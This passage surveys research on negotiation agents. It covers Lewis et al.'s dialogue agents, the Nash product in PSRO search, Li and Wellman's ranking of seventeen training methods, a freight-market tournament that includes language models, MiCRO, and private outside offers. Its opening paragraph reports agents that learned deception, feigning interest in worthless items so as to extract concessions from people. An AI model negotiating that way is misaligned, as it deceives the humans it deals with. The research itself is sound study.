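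Some agents feigned interest in items they did not value. In one game, an agent valued each of two hats at 5 and had no use for the four books or the ball. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for only the hats and got them, scoring 10 to the person's 6. Lewis and colleagues call this learned deception. They found numerous cases but did not report how often it happened. The behavior does not require the agent to represent what its partner believes. An agent that sends whichever message leads to the highest simulated score will open with an excessive demand if the simulated partner responds well to it.

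### Why better English was not enough

In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2017) attributed the damage to the agents' language to the network's use of the same parameters to control what an agent says and how it says it. An update meant to make the agent ask for more can also spoil its grammar. Their agent first picks one of 50 learned message types and then puts it into words. Reinforcement learning changes only the choice of type, and it improved the agents' rewards without making their messages drift away from human language.

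Stubbornness remained a problem. In *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, He, Chen and colleagues (2018) repeated the reinforcement learning without rollouts or the corrective updates on human dialogues. The resulting agent reached agreement with people 33% of the time, compared with 70% for the imitator, and people rated how human it seemed at 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.8. They also trained an agent that learned only which offers to make and took its sentences from human dialogues. It was rated 2.8 but still reached agreement only 38% of the time.

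He et al. blamed the simulated partner, which often agreed after the agent insisted for a few turns, whereas people became annoyed. They did better with a partly hand-written strategy. When the players disagreed, the agent gave up the item for which its own valuation minus its partner's was lowest, and asked for one that it believed its partner didn't want. This agent reached agreement 72% of the time, and it and the people each averaged 5.2 points.

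Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) found in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* that agents relying on a fixed set of dialogues could achieve high payoffs or cooperation, but not both. Having an expert annotate new situations during training helped the agents earn higher payoffs and reach more efficient deals with both simulated partners and people.

### Searching over what the partner might want

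In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023, with a revised version published in 2025 at IJCAI, an AI conference), Li, Lanctot and colleagues trained agents without any human data. Players exchange structured offers instead of English, and the game ends without a deal if the players haven't agreed after ten turns.

Their agents choose an offer by tree search, which simulates many ways that the game could continue. Each simulation has four steps:

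1. Guess the partner's values. A neural network looks at the agent's own values and the offers so far, and gives a probability for each value from 0 to 10 for each type of item. The agent draws one value per type and adjusts them so that the pool is worth 10.
2. Guess the partner's policy. The agent draws one from the population it trained against, favoring policies that would probably have made the offers it has seen.
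3. Play on from the current position. The guessed policy moves for the partner. On its own turns, the agent picks the move a with the highest value of

   Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q is the average result so far of move a in situation s, P is the probability that a policy network gives that move, N(s) is the number of earlier visits to s, and N(s, a) is the number of times the agent tried a there. The constant c sets how much the search explores.
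4. Stop when the game ends or reaches a situation that is new to the search. If the situation is new, a value network estimates the result. Include the result in the average for every move the agent made on the way.

After 300 simulations, the agent makes the move that it tried most often.

In the second step, the agent applies Bayes' rule. Suppose that half of the policies in the population have a 90% chance of opening with a demand for everything, and the other half have a 10% chance. If the other player opens with that demand, the agent assigns a 90% probability to its policy being from the first half. The agent also considers the guessed values, because a policy that gives up the hats easily when they are worthless may hold on to them when they have value.

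The networks learn from games played with the search. The value network learns to predict the final result, and the policy network learns to predict which moves the search will favor. The guessing network learns from the partner's true values, which the simulator records.

Li and colleagues compared this search method with a deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table. Against weak partners, the search method reached high scores after far fewer games than the DQN. Against a partner trained in self-play, it reached a score that the DQN had not matched after 20,000 games. At first, its learned guesses about the partner's values were about as useful as picking possible values at random. By the end, they worked about as well as exact probabilities, or even as knowing the true values.

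This comparison could use exact probabilities because little is hidden in Deal or No Deal. Li and colleagues counted only 142 different sets of values for each player. Games whose possibilities can't all be listed require a learned estimate instead.

### Two uses for the Nash product

Li and colleagues used this search to train each new policy in PSRO, which they ran for 15 to 20 rounds. Every round needs a rule for mixing the existing policies into a set of opponents. One of the rules they introduced picks the mixture x that maximizes the Nash product, or equivalently its logarithm,

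log(u₁(x) − d₁) + log(u₂(x) − d₂).

Here x gives a probability to each pair of policies, and u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the players' average payoffs. Any local maximum of the logarithm is also a global maximum, so a program can find it by moving uphill in small steps. At each step, a point for player i has weight proportional to 1/(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ). If player 1 averages 8 points and player 2 averages 2, a point for player 2 counts four times as much as a point for player 1. The mixture therefore shifts towards policies that help the player who is doing worse.

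The Nash product can also serve as the target of the search. In the fourth step, the agent can score a simulated deal by something other than its own payoff. The table applies the four targets that Li and colleagues tried to three ways of dividing one book, two hats and three balls. Player 1 values each hat at 3 and every other item at 1, and player 2 values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. Player 1 takes both hats in the first deal, both hats and two balls in the second, and everything in the third. Its payoff comes first:

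| Search target for player 1 | Deal worth 6, 10 | Deal worth 8, 6 | Deal worth 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Own payoff minus half of any shortfall | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Sum of payoffs | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| Nash product | 60 | 48 | 0 |

The second target penalizes player 1 for getting less than its partner but not for getting more, so it captures envy rather than fairness in general. Every target except the first depends on the partner's payoff, which the agent estimates from its guess about the partner's values.

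By combining mixing rules, search targets and ways of choosing moves after training, Li and colleagues produced 112 agents. They added an independent learner, a DQN trained in self-play, and had every pair of agents play each other. From the results they selected five agents to play with people:

| Agent | Reason for selection | Opponents in training | Search target | Moves when playing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
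| Independent | Highest payoff among independent learners | Itself | None | Learned policy |
| Competitive 1 | High payoff in the tournament | Broad equilibrium mixture | Own payoff minus half of any shortfall | Learned policies |
| Competitive 2 | High payoff in the tournament | Broad equilibrium mixture | Own payoff | Learned policies |
| Cooperative | Best for both players together | All earlier policies equally | Nash product | New search each turn |
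| Fair | Smallest gap between payoffs | Broad equilibrium mixture | Nash product | New search each turn |

A broad equilibrium mixture spreads probability over as many policies as the type of equilibrium allows. None of the five agents was trained against opponents chosen using the Nash product, so the human study tests the product only as a search target. The evidence for using it to choose training opponents comes from simulations, including a three-player trading game called Colored Trails, in which mixtures based on the Nash product led to the most efficient trades.

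### What people and agents earned

The final sample had 346 people, all of whom had passed a test on the rules. Of these, 217 played against each other and 129 played against the agents. Each person was due to play five games, either against five different people or once against each agent. A game ended after a deal, ten turns or 120 seconds. People received $2.50 for taking part and 10 cents for every point.

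Pairs of people reached a deal in 482 of 483 games, and people and agents did so in 526 of 547. The table shows average payoffs, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Agent | People's payoff | Agent's payoff | Average of the two | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.86 (5.37–6.40) | 6.50 (5.93–7.06) | 6.18 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 (4.56–5.63) | 5.49 (4.87–6.11) | 5.30 | 28.1 |
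| Competitive 2 | 6.00 (5.49–6.55) | 5.54 (4.96–6.10) | 5.76 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 (6.23–7.20) | 6.17 (5.66–6.64) | 6.44 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 7.39 (6.89–7.87) | 5.98 (5.44–6.49) | 6.69 | 44.2 |

People who played each other averaged 6.93 points, with an interval from 6.72 to 7.14. The independent learner earned the most of the five agents, but less than this. Its lead over the Fair agent was only half a point, and their intervals overlap. The agents differed more clearly in how much people earned when playing them. People earned 1.5 points more with the Fair agent than with the independent learner, and those intervals are far apart.

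Most of the lost value came from poor deals. Excluding failed games raises the average payoff across all the agents and their partners from about 6.1 to 6.3, while people playing each other still averaged 6.9. The agents and their partners usually agreed, but their deals gave items to the player who valued them less more often than deals between people did.

Despite its name, the Fair agent was generous to people rather than even-handed. Li and colleagues selected it because it produced small payoff gaps with other agents, but it earned an average of 1.41 points less than the people it played, the widest average gap of the five agents. The other agents may have been more unequal within single games, with some gaps favoring the agent and others the person, so that they partly canceled out in the average.

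These results leave out games that ran out of time, which were more common with agents (15.2%) than between people (6.3%). If each timeout counted as a failure, the agreement rate would be about 82% with agents and 94% between people. Li and colleagues had the agents wait about ten seconds before each move, which used up some of the time. If some agents had more timeouts than others, counting timeouts could also change the ranking.

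### Choosing agents by simulated play

The tournament poorly predicted how much an agent would earn with people. The independent learner and the two competitive agents ranked highest there by their own payoffs. With people, the independent learner again came first, but the competitive agents earned less than the Cooperative and Fair agents. Selecting agents by joint payoff worked better. The Cooperative agent ranked first on that measure in the tournament and second with people, behind the Fair agent.

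The choice of simulated partner explains much of the difference. The table shows each agent's Nash product when it negotiates with three kinds of partner. The middle column is the average of the agent's results against the Cooperative and Fair agents.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With Cooperative and Fair agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 23.5 | 38.8 | 38.1 |
| Competitive 1 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 28.1 |
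| Competitive 2 | 25.4 | 29.2 | 33.1 |
| Cooperative | 44.5 | 44.1 | 41.4 |
| Fair | 42.6 | 43.1 | 44.2 |

For every agent, results against the two cooperative partners are within about four points of the results with people. Self-play results are much further off for the independent learner. Two copies of it averaged about 4.8 points each, but it earned 6.5 with people, who were more accommodating than its copy. It ranked last by Nash product in self-play but third with people.

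This match is visible only in hindsight, is based on five agents, and depends on people behaving as they did in this study. The people who negotiated with the stubborn agents of Lewis and colleagues were much less accommodating, so an agent chosen for its results against cooperative partners could have done badly with them. It would be safer to test agents against several kinds of partner and check a few of the results with people before selecting any agent.

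Adding rivals can also change the outcome. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in a simulated market, where a policy trained on isolated negotiations made far fewer deals once other agents competed for the same scarce demand. Training the same kind of policy against rivals prevented this collapse, but the new policy failed because its inputs in the tournament did not match those it had seen in training. A two-player test would not have revealed this failure.

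### Limits of the human study

Li and colleagues tested only one trained example of each agent, so the differences among the five agents may not reflect the methods behind them. It is also hard to attribute the good results of the Cooperative and Fair agents to the Nash product. They were the only two agents that used it as their search target, but they were also the only two that ran a new search on every turn and updated their beliefs about the person. A competitive agent with the same ability to adapt might have earned more from people. Testing that would require agents that differ only in their search target.

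Structured offers removed most of the problems with the English version. Nobody could misread an offer, enter a different deal by mistake or take offense at a repeated sentence. The high agreement rate is therefore not proof that the training method solved the earlier stubbornness.

The stakes were also small. An entire pool was worth a dollar to a person, and the 1.5 points that separated the Fair agent from the independent learner were worth 15 cents. People could reject a deal out of irritation without losing much money, but they also had little reason to spend time working out the agent's preferences.

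Finally, each person played each agent only once, so people could not punish the independent learner in a later game or discover how much more the Fair agent would concede if they held out.

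## Seventeen training methods compared under two sets of bargaining rules

Li and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each agent with people. Li and Wellman trained ten copies with each of their methods and had them all play each other at the same item-division game. They ran the comparison twice, once with no penalty for delay and once with a penalty.

### The two versions of the game

Li and Wellman write the game as Barg(T, ε, γ). T is the maximum number of rounds, ε is the chance in each round that the game ends without a deal, and γ is the discount factor. If the players agree in round t, a player whose items are worth v points to it receives γᵗv.

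In Barg(10, 0, 1), players lose nothing by delaying a deal until the deadline, so whoever makes the last offer that the other can still accept has the same power as the proposer in an ultimatum game.

In Barg(30, 0.125, 0.935), each round of delay multiplies a deal's expected value by 0.875 × 0.935, or about 0.82. After four rounds of delay, a 10-point deal has an expected value of about 4.5. The deadline hardly matters, because only about 2% of games without an agreement would last until round 30.

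Fourteen of the seventeen methods involve learning:

- Two train with PPO in self-play. Independent PPO gives each player its own networks, and multiagent PPO (MAPPO) has the players share them.
- Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) also uses self-play, but adjusts the rewards to discourage abrupt departures from a reference policy.
- Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) trains a best response to the opponent's past behavior, which a second network summarizes.
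- Two come from PSRO. One plays the final mixture of policies and the other plays only the last policies added.
- Fictitious Co-Play saves policies of different skill levels from 32 self-play runs and trains a best response to all of them.
- Seven use tree search, during training, during play or both.

The other three follow fixed rules. The hardliner never accepts an offer and always demands a share worth the full 10 points to itself. The always-accept strategy takes any offer and proposes at random if it moves first. The third makes every move at random.

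### From training runs to a ranking

The evaluation has five steps:

1. Train each method ten times with different random seeds. Each run produces a policy for moving first and one for moving second.
2. Have the results of every run play those of every other run, and themselves, for 20,000 games per pairing. Record the average payoffs.
3. For each method, draw ten runs at random from its ten, allowing repeats. Average the payoffs over the drawn runs to get a table with one row and one column per method. This table is the meta-game, and its strategies are the training methods.
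4. Find an equilibrium mixture σ* of the meta-game and calculate each method's regret against it.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times. The spread of the results shows how far the ranking depends on which runs happened to turn out well. Statisticians call this bootstrapping.

A method's payoff against itself comes mostly from cross-play, since only 10 of the 100 pairings between its runs match a run with itself. A method therefore scores badly against itself if each run develops a convention that the others don't share.

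The regret of method m is

max u(m′, σ*) − u(m, σ*),

where u(m, σ*) is its average payoff against opponents drawn from σ*, and the maximum is over all seventeen methods m′. Zero regret means that no other method in the table does better against these opponents. A new method still might.

An example with invented payoffs shows why regret and average payoff can disagree. Each cell gives the payoff of the method in that row:

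| | Against balanced | Against tough | Against pushover | Average | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Tough | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 2 |
| Pushover | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.67 | 1 |

The tough method has the highest average because it takes everything from the pushover. But the balanced method scores higher than the other two against balanced and tough opponents, and higher than the pushover against every opponent. So a self-interested player would never choose the pushover, and without pushovers, nobody would choose the tough method either. The only equilibrium is for everyone to use the balanced method, and the tough method has the highest regret against that equilibrium. Adding a second, identical pushover to the table would raise the tough method's average to 6.25 without changing anyone's regret.

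Many meta-games have several equilibria, and regret depends on which one the researcher uses. Li and Wellman choose the one with the highest entropy, −Σσ(m) log σ(m), which spreads probability over the methods as evenly as an equilibrium allows. This choice favors methods that do well against a variety of competent opponents.

The maximum-entropy rule has a drawback in bargaining. Suppose that each of two methods scores 6 when paired with itself and 4 when paired with the other (again, these numbers are invented). The equilibria are for everyone to use the first method, for everyone to use the second, or for players to mix the two evenly. The rule picks the mixture, in which players often fail to coordinate and average 5 instead of 6.

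### The results

The table lists the methods by their regret when delay is free. The average payoff gives every opponent equal weight.

| Method | Regret, free delay | Regret, costly delay | Average payoff, free delay | Average payoff, costly delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-NaD with search in play | 0.002 | 0.000 | 6.16 | 6.15 |
| Gumbel search | 0.010 | 0.005 | 6.22 | 6.08 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.045 | 5.98 | 6.12 |
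| AlphaZero-style search | 0.092 | 0.075 | 6.07 | 6.06 |
| MAPPO with search in play | 0.354 | 0.729 | 6.04 | 5.66 |
| PSRO, last policies | 0.414 | 0.906 | 5.89 | 5.39 |
| PSRO, final mixture | 0.417 | 0.488 | 5.90 | 5.69 |
| Independent PPO with search in play | 0.480 | 0.450 | 6.09 | 5.82 |
| Gumbel search, network only | 0.575 | 0.294 | 5.81 | 5.83 |
| MAPPO | 0.721 | 1.135 | 5.60 | 5.31 |
| Independent PPO | 0.766 | 0.749 | 5.65 | 5.50 |
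| NFSP | 0.806 | 0.421 | 5.77 | 5.79 |
| AlphaZero-style search, network only | 0.843 | 0.412 | 5.57 | 5.67 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 1.116 | 0.360 | 5.80 | 5.86 |
| Hardliner | 1.801 | 4.542 | 4.02 | 2.69 |
| Always accept | 3.189 | 1.918 | 3.77 | 4.35 |
| Random | 4.274 | 4.161 | 2.39 | 2.37 |

The same four methods rank highest, in the same order, under both sets of rules. Their lead over the other methods is clear, but their order is less certain. With free delay, the 95% confidence intervals of the top three overlap.

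Ranking the methods by average payoff instead of regret would change the order. When delay carries no penalty, independent PPO with search in play has the third-highest average payoff but only the eighth-lowest regret, so much of its average comes from playing weaker opponents. R-NaD without search is sixth by average and third by regret.

PSRO ranked near the middle despite a larger training budget. It ran 32 rounds of best-response training, and each best response trained on about a million games, as many as an entire self-play run.

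### Why the rules change the ranking

When delay is free, each of the hardliner's deals is worth exactly 10 points to it, so its average of 4.02 means that it reached a deal in about 40% of its games. The Nash products that Li and Wellman report imply that methods in the equilibrium earned about 6.6 points each. Subtracting the hardliner's regret from that figure gives its score against equilibrium opponents, which is about 4.8 points with free delay, somewhat better than its 4.02 average, and 2.1 with costly delay.

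When delay doesn't reduce the deal's value, an opponent can keep making counteroffers until its last chance and then accept whatever the hardliner has left it, so the hardliner still gets its 10 points. If delay does reduce the value, the same resistance uses up most of it, and the opponent rarely reaches a round it knows is the last. This probably explains why the hardliner's regret rises above even that of random play.

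The always-accept strategy also benefits from making delay costly. When delay is free, opponents can open with an extreme demand and concede later if it is rejected, but this strategy accepts it at once. Costly delay makes an extreme opening riskier, which gives opponents reason to start with a more moderate offer. By the same rough calculation, always accepting earned about 3.4 points against equilibrium opponents with free delay and 4.7 with costly delay.

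Fictitious Co-Play learned agreeable strategies that close a high proportion of deals, and Li and Wellman suggest this is why it does better when early deals are worth more. Its partners also benefit, and with costly delay its Nash product against equilibrium opponents was 43.3, almost the same as the 43.7 achieved by the method with the lowest regret.

The two versions of the game differ in all three parameters, so the experiment cannot show which of them caused these shifts. A general tendency toward quick deals does not explain every change either, since MAPPO and PSRO's last policies did worse in the version that penalized delay.

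### What search during play adds

A trained network can choose a move immediately, or the agent can use the network to guide a search first. Gumbel search, which Li and Wellman introduced, works as follows:

1. Score each legal move by the network's preference for it plus random noise, and keep the best 16.
2. Simulate the rest of the game about three times for each. Every simulation starts by drawing values for the partner that fit its offers so far, on the assumption that it plays like the agent's own network.
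3. Use the results to update the scores and drop the worse half of the moves.
4. Repeat with about 6 simulations for each of the 8 remaining moves, then 12 for each of 4 and 25 for each of 2. Play the move that survives.

This procedure spends most of the 200 simulations on the moves that are hardest to tell apart. The AlphaZero-style version instead plays the move that it visited most often. The table shows how much search during play reduces the regret of the same kind of trained network:

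| Network trained with | Free delay: network only | Free delay: with search | Costly delay: network only | Costly delay: with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel search | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.294 | 0.005 |
| AlphaZero-style search | 0.843 | 0.092 | 0.412 | 0.075 |
| MAPPO | 0.721 | 0.354 | 1.135 | 0.729 |
| Independent PPO | 0.766 | 0.480 | 0.749 | 0.450 |
| R-NaD | 0.045 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.000 |

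Search helped in all ten comparisons. With free delay, it helped most when the network had also trained with search, probably because such a network has learned to estimate the situations that the search reaches. Search did not make up for weaker training, since R-NaD without search had far lower regret than either PPO method with search. The searching agents used much more computation per move, so the comparisons do not show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation.

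### When a method is the best reply to itself

Li and Wellman also drew a graph of best replies, with an arrow from each method to the one that earns the most against it. The hardliner is the best reply to the always-accept strategy. R-NaD with search is the best reply to many methods under both sets of rules.

Some methods have a self-edge, an arrow from the method back to itself. If everyone used such a method, nobody could gain by switching to another in the table, so each self-edge marks an equilibrium of the meta-game. When several methods have self-edges, the regrets depend on which equilibrium is chosen.

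Both PPO methods often had self-edges, which Li and Wellman link to the tendency of self-play agents to overfit to their own kind. A self-edge alone does not establish overfitting, because R-NaD with search almost always had one and still had the lowest regret. NFSP and Fictitious Co-Play had no strong self-edges. Both train against an even mixture of opponents, which may keep them from adapting too closely to any one opponent.

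### The ranking since 2024

A later study gives reason to doubt PPO's poor results. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had underrated PPO because they tuned it badly. Their study covers five zero-sum games with hidden information, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe where players cannot see each other's moves, and measures exploitability, the average amount a worst-case opponent would win.

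Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms in each game, then retrained the best five settings with ten new seeds. Over 7,000 training runs, PPO and two similar methods matched or beat NFSP, R-NaD and PSRO, which was largely uncompetitive.

They attribute the success to three features that PPO shares with magnetic mirror descent, a method with strong results in these games. Both raise the expected payoff, keep the policy from becoming too predictable, and limit the size of each update. Keeping the policy from becoming too predictable requires a larger bonus for randomness than researchers normally use in single-agent problems. Li and Wellman gave this bonus a weight of 0.01 and describe tuning only the learning rates. R-NaD has a built-in safeguard against abrupt changes, so some of its lead over PPO may come from tuning.

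The new results do not overturn the bargaining ranking, because exploitability is an adequate measure only in zero-sum games. Rudolph and colleagues also tested only one version of PSRO and stopped training after 10 million steps, although preliminary runs suggested that all the algorithms were still improving at that point. A fair test would repeat Li and Wellman's comparison with PPO tuned as carefully as it was for the zero-sum games.

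*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since introduced VRPO, which achieved over 15% lower exploitability than independent PPO, MAPPO and magnetic mirror descent in mid-sized games, while using about 5% more computation.

### A market with rival negotiators

Each of Li and Wellman's games had only two players, whereas the November 2026 tournament in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* has nine programs acting as shippers and nine as carriers in a simulated freight market. Every shipper negotiates a price with every carrier over at most 12 turns. A matching procedure then pairs them up, with shippers preferring the lowest agreed price and carriers the highest. A program can therefore agree on a good price and still lose the business to a rival.

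The nine programs include fixed rules, a search over sampled opponents, optimizers that estimate what the other side will accept, imitation learners and two policies trained with PPO. In the balanced market, all nine were on both sides. In the other two conditions, one side had only seven, and the tournament rotated through all 36 ways of leaving two out. The table shows six of the carriers. Margins are in dollars relative to the route's reference price, and a carrier without a match scores zero.

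| Carrier | Matched, balanced | Matched, shippers scarce | Margin, balanced | Margin, shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation learner | 79% | 62% | 98.5 | 65.1 |
| PPO, trained without rivals | 62% | 16% | 90.4 | 40.8 |
| Optimizer | 80% | 69% | 83.5 | 64.4 |
| Sampling search | 69% | 23% | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| PPO, trained with rivals | 92% | 92% | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| Fixed rules | 93% | 94% | −45.8 | −62.1 |

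The policy trained without rivals was never penalized in training for being undercut. It beat all eight other carriers when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it earned about $250 for each match it kept but lost most of its potential matches to cheaper carriers.

The policy trained with rivals had the opposite problem. As a shipper, it opened at about 94% of the highest price it could legally offer, and the carrier accepted immediately. The tournament paper attributes this to an input that describes the agent's other negotiations. The input was constant during training, so the policy never learned to use it, and the program kept it constant during the tournament. This explanation is plausible, but no one has tested it by retraining the policy with the real input.

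Nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters also took part in smaller markets. Against the strongest optimizer and the better imitation learner, they lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. Llama 3.3 70B made the highest average profit of any shipper in these markets, $1,264, but its lead was not statistically significant. The largest DeepSeek model found a match only 2.5% of the time because it kept exceeding a 90-second limit on the single workstation that ran it. All nine were open models far behind the best of late 2026, and each had only one prompt, so these results are weak evidence of what language models can now do.

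The scoring rule also made some failures look like successes. Four language models significantly beat the fixed-rule carrier, but two of them did so mainly by failing to find a match, which scored zero, while the fixed-rule carrier accepted deals at a loss.

The tournament ranks programs by their average results against one set of opponents, so a different set could change the rankings, as in the invented example. The tournament uses synthetic prices, and its authors work for a company that develops freight negotiation software.

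### Can a bargaining test be too easy?

If a simple program wins a negotiation contest, the contest may not test the abilities its designers had in mind. De Jonge made this objection in *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) about the standard problems of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual contest between negotiating programs. In these problems, a deal settles several issues, and its value to each side is a weighted sum over those issues.

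De Jonge's program, MiCRO, does not learn or try to work out what its opponent wants. It lists all possible deals from best to worst for itself and follows three rules:

1. If it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent, propose the next deal on the list.
2. Otherwise, repeat one of its earlier offers at random.
3. Accept any offer at least as good for itself as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose.

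MiCRO makes two different offers against a hardliner that repeats a single demand, then stops conceding. It outperformed leading programs from several years of the ANAC competition. De Jonge later proved that MiCRO is optimal among a certain class of strategies under conditions that ANAC problems usually meet.

*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) reports that MiCRO came only ninth of 19 in the 2022 competition, which ranked programs by average score. A later analysis found that it formed the best equilibrium of any program entered. In 2023 it came second of 15.

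According to *Analysis of Learning Agents in Automated Negotiation*, the competition moved to negotiations among more than two parties in 2015 and to partly unknown preferences in 2019. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues adapted MiCRO to three-party negotiations by making it concede only as fast as its slowest-conceding opponent, so that two conceding programs could not end up giving everything to a third that conceded nothing. It averaged 81.4 points out of 100 against three past winners, whose averages ranged from 75.8 to 80.5. Its lead over the runner-up may be due to chance, but it did as well as programs that model their opponents.

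*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* responds that MiCRO exploits the simple structure of preferences in ANAC problems, whereas the difficulty in the freight market comes from rivals and scarcity. In that market, the carriers that learned from data or estimated what the other side would accept did best, and the two rule-based carriers finished last in every condition. If so, whether a more sophisticated strategy helps would depend on what makes the environment hard.

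The evidence supports only part of this reply. MiCRO did not take part, and the rule-based programs concede on their own schedule instead of matching the opponent's concessions. The pattern also disappears among shippers. In the balanced condition, the simplest rule-based shipper had the second-highest average profit, while the strongest optimizer and the better imitation learner came seventh and eighth. The only statistically significant differences involved the PPO policy trained with rivals, which did worse than all the others.

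The objection is also relevant to Li and Wellman's comparison, because the item game adds up separate values too. Their three fixed strategies are all extreme, so the results do not show whether a simple program that concedes gradually could compete with the trained agents.

MiCRO itself would probably concede too slowly. In the earlier example with one book, two hats and three balls, each player can make at most five proposals in a ten-round game. Player 1's five best deals are worth 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8 points to it, and player 2's are worth 10, 10, 10, 8 and 8. Player 1's proposals are worth at most 6 to player 2, and player 2's are worth at most 7 to player 1, so two copies of MiCRO would reach the deadline without a deal. A version that conceded in larger steps would be a better test of whether the item game needs learning.

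## Bargaining with a private outside offer: trained policies and language models

Two copies of MiCRO that ran out of time in the item game would both score zero, so each would have done better to accept almost any offer. That is no longer true for a player with an outside offer, which has to judge when to walk away. If the outside offer is private, the other player has to guess how much to concede.

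### How an outside offer removes deals

*PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models that negotiate, calls the value of a party's best outside offer its BATNA, and looks for deals that give every party strictly more than that. The same rule works for the pool of one book, two hats and three balls. Player 1 values each hat at 3 and every other item at 1. Player 2 values the book at 4, each ball at 2 and the hats at nothing. Suppose that player 2's outside offer is worth 5 points. The table shows what happens as player 1's outside offer improves, with player 1's payoff first in the last column:

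| Player 1's outside offer | Acceptable deals, out of 24 | Pareto-efficient deals among them | Deal with the highest Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 3 | 6, 10 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 6, 10 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 7, 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 7, 8 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 8, 6 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | None |

Suppose both outside offers are worth 5. If player 1 takes only the two hats, players 1 and 2 gain 1 and 5 points over their outside offers, so the Nash product is 5. If player 1 also gets a ball, the gains are 2 and 3, and the product is 6. A better outside offer therefore improves player 1's terms as long as a deal is still possible.

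When player 1's outside offer reaches 8, no deal gives both players more than they already have. The hats deal would still give them 16 points together, against 13 if they don't agree. Player 2 would gain 5 points from it and player 1 would lose only 2, but player 2 can compensate player 1 only with items from the pool, so player 1 is right to walk away. In games with outside offers, a failed negotiation is therefore not necessarily a mistake, and researchers cannot judge agents by agreement rate alone.

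Outside offers also change what remains to negotiate. In the table, most acceptable deals are inefficient at first, but the inefficient ones soon become unacceptable. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2025) examined a larger game for language models, with 720 possible deals, and found that almost every acceptable deal was efficient. The negotiators shared the task of finding an acceptable deal, but once they had one, a party could almost always improve its score only at another's expense.

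Outside offers often come from a player's other negotiations. In the freight market of *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, each program receives the latest offers in its own negotiations but no information about its rivals' negotiations. The programs reduce this information to one number, the fraction of their other negotiations that have closed or already have a good enough offer.

### When it pays to reveal an outside offer

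*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) added private outside offers to the item game. Each player's outside offer is a bundle of items worth up to 10 points to that player. On its turn, a player can accept the latest proposal, walk away or make a new proposal. When it makes a proposal, it can also reveal whether its outside offer is high (more than 5 points) or low. It can stay silent, but it cannot lie. If either player walks away, or nobody accepts within five rounds, both receive their outside offers.

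Suppose player 1's outside offer is worth either 2 or 7 points, player 2's is worth 5, and player 2 is about to make a final proposal. Player 2 can propose the hats deal, which is worth 10 points to it but which player 1 will accept only if its own outside offer is worth 2. Or it can propose a deal worth 8 to player 1 and 6 to itself, which player 1 will always accept. If q is the probability that player 1's outside offer is worth 7, proposing the hats deal gives player 2 an average of 10 − 5q points, which is more than 6 when q is below 0.8.

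Player 2 will therefore usually propose the hats deal. A player 1 with a high outside offer then walks away with 7 points and leaves player 2 with 5. If player 1 reveals its high offer first, player 2 proposes the other deal, and each player gets one more point.

This works only because players cannot lie. If the message were cheap talk, a player 1 with a low offer would also claim a high one to get 8 points instead of 6. When signals are truthful and players with high offers always reveal them, player 2 can also infer from silence that player 1 has a low offer.

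The real game is harder than this example because the signal is coarse. If player 2 learns only that player 1's outside offer is above 5, it still doesn't know whether 7 points will be enough.

Konicki and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.99, so delay reduces a deal's value very little. A 10-point deal in the fifth round is still worth 9.6 points. Player 1 moves first in each round, so it makes the last proposal anyone can accept, and player 2 then chooses between that proposal and its outside offer. Under the outside-option principle, a fallback too poor to be worth taking has no effect. The principle does not carry over to this game, because even a small outside offer raises the minimum that player 1 has to propose.

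### A simplified game tree

Ordinary PSRO uses a payoff table over whole policies, so the solver can choose one policy or mix several, but it can't combine the opening of one with the later moves of another. Konicki and colleagues use tree-exploiting PSRO, which replaces the table with a simplified game tree. At each decision point in the tree, a player chooses a policy and whether to reveal its outside offer, then follows that policy until its next decision point. With three policies available at each of four decision points, a player has 3⁴ = 81 policy combinations instead of three.

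The method works as follows:

1. Start with a small tree. Chance decides whether each player's outside offer is high or low, and each player has one policy, an untrained neural network.
2. Compute an equilibrium of the tree.
3. For each player, train a new policy in the full game against the other player's equilibrium strategy. The policies are deep Q-networks.
4. At each of the player's decision points, estimate how much it would gain by switching to the new policy there, and multiply this by the probability of reaching that point. Choose M points at random, favoring those with the highest results.
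5. Add the new policy at those points, simulate the new combinations to estimate their payoffs, and go back to step 2.

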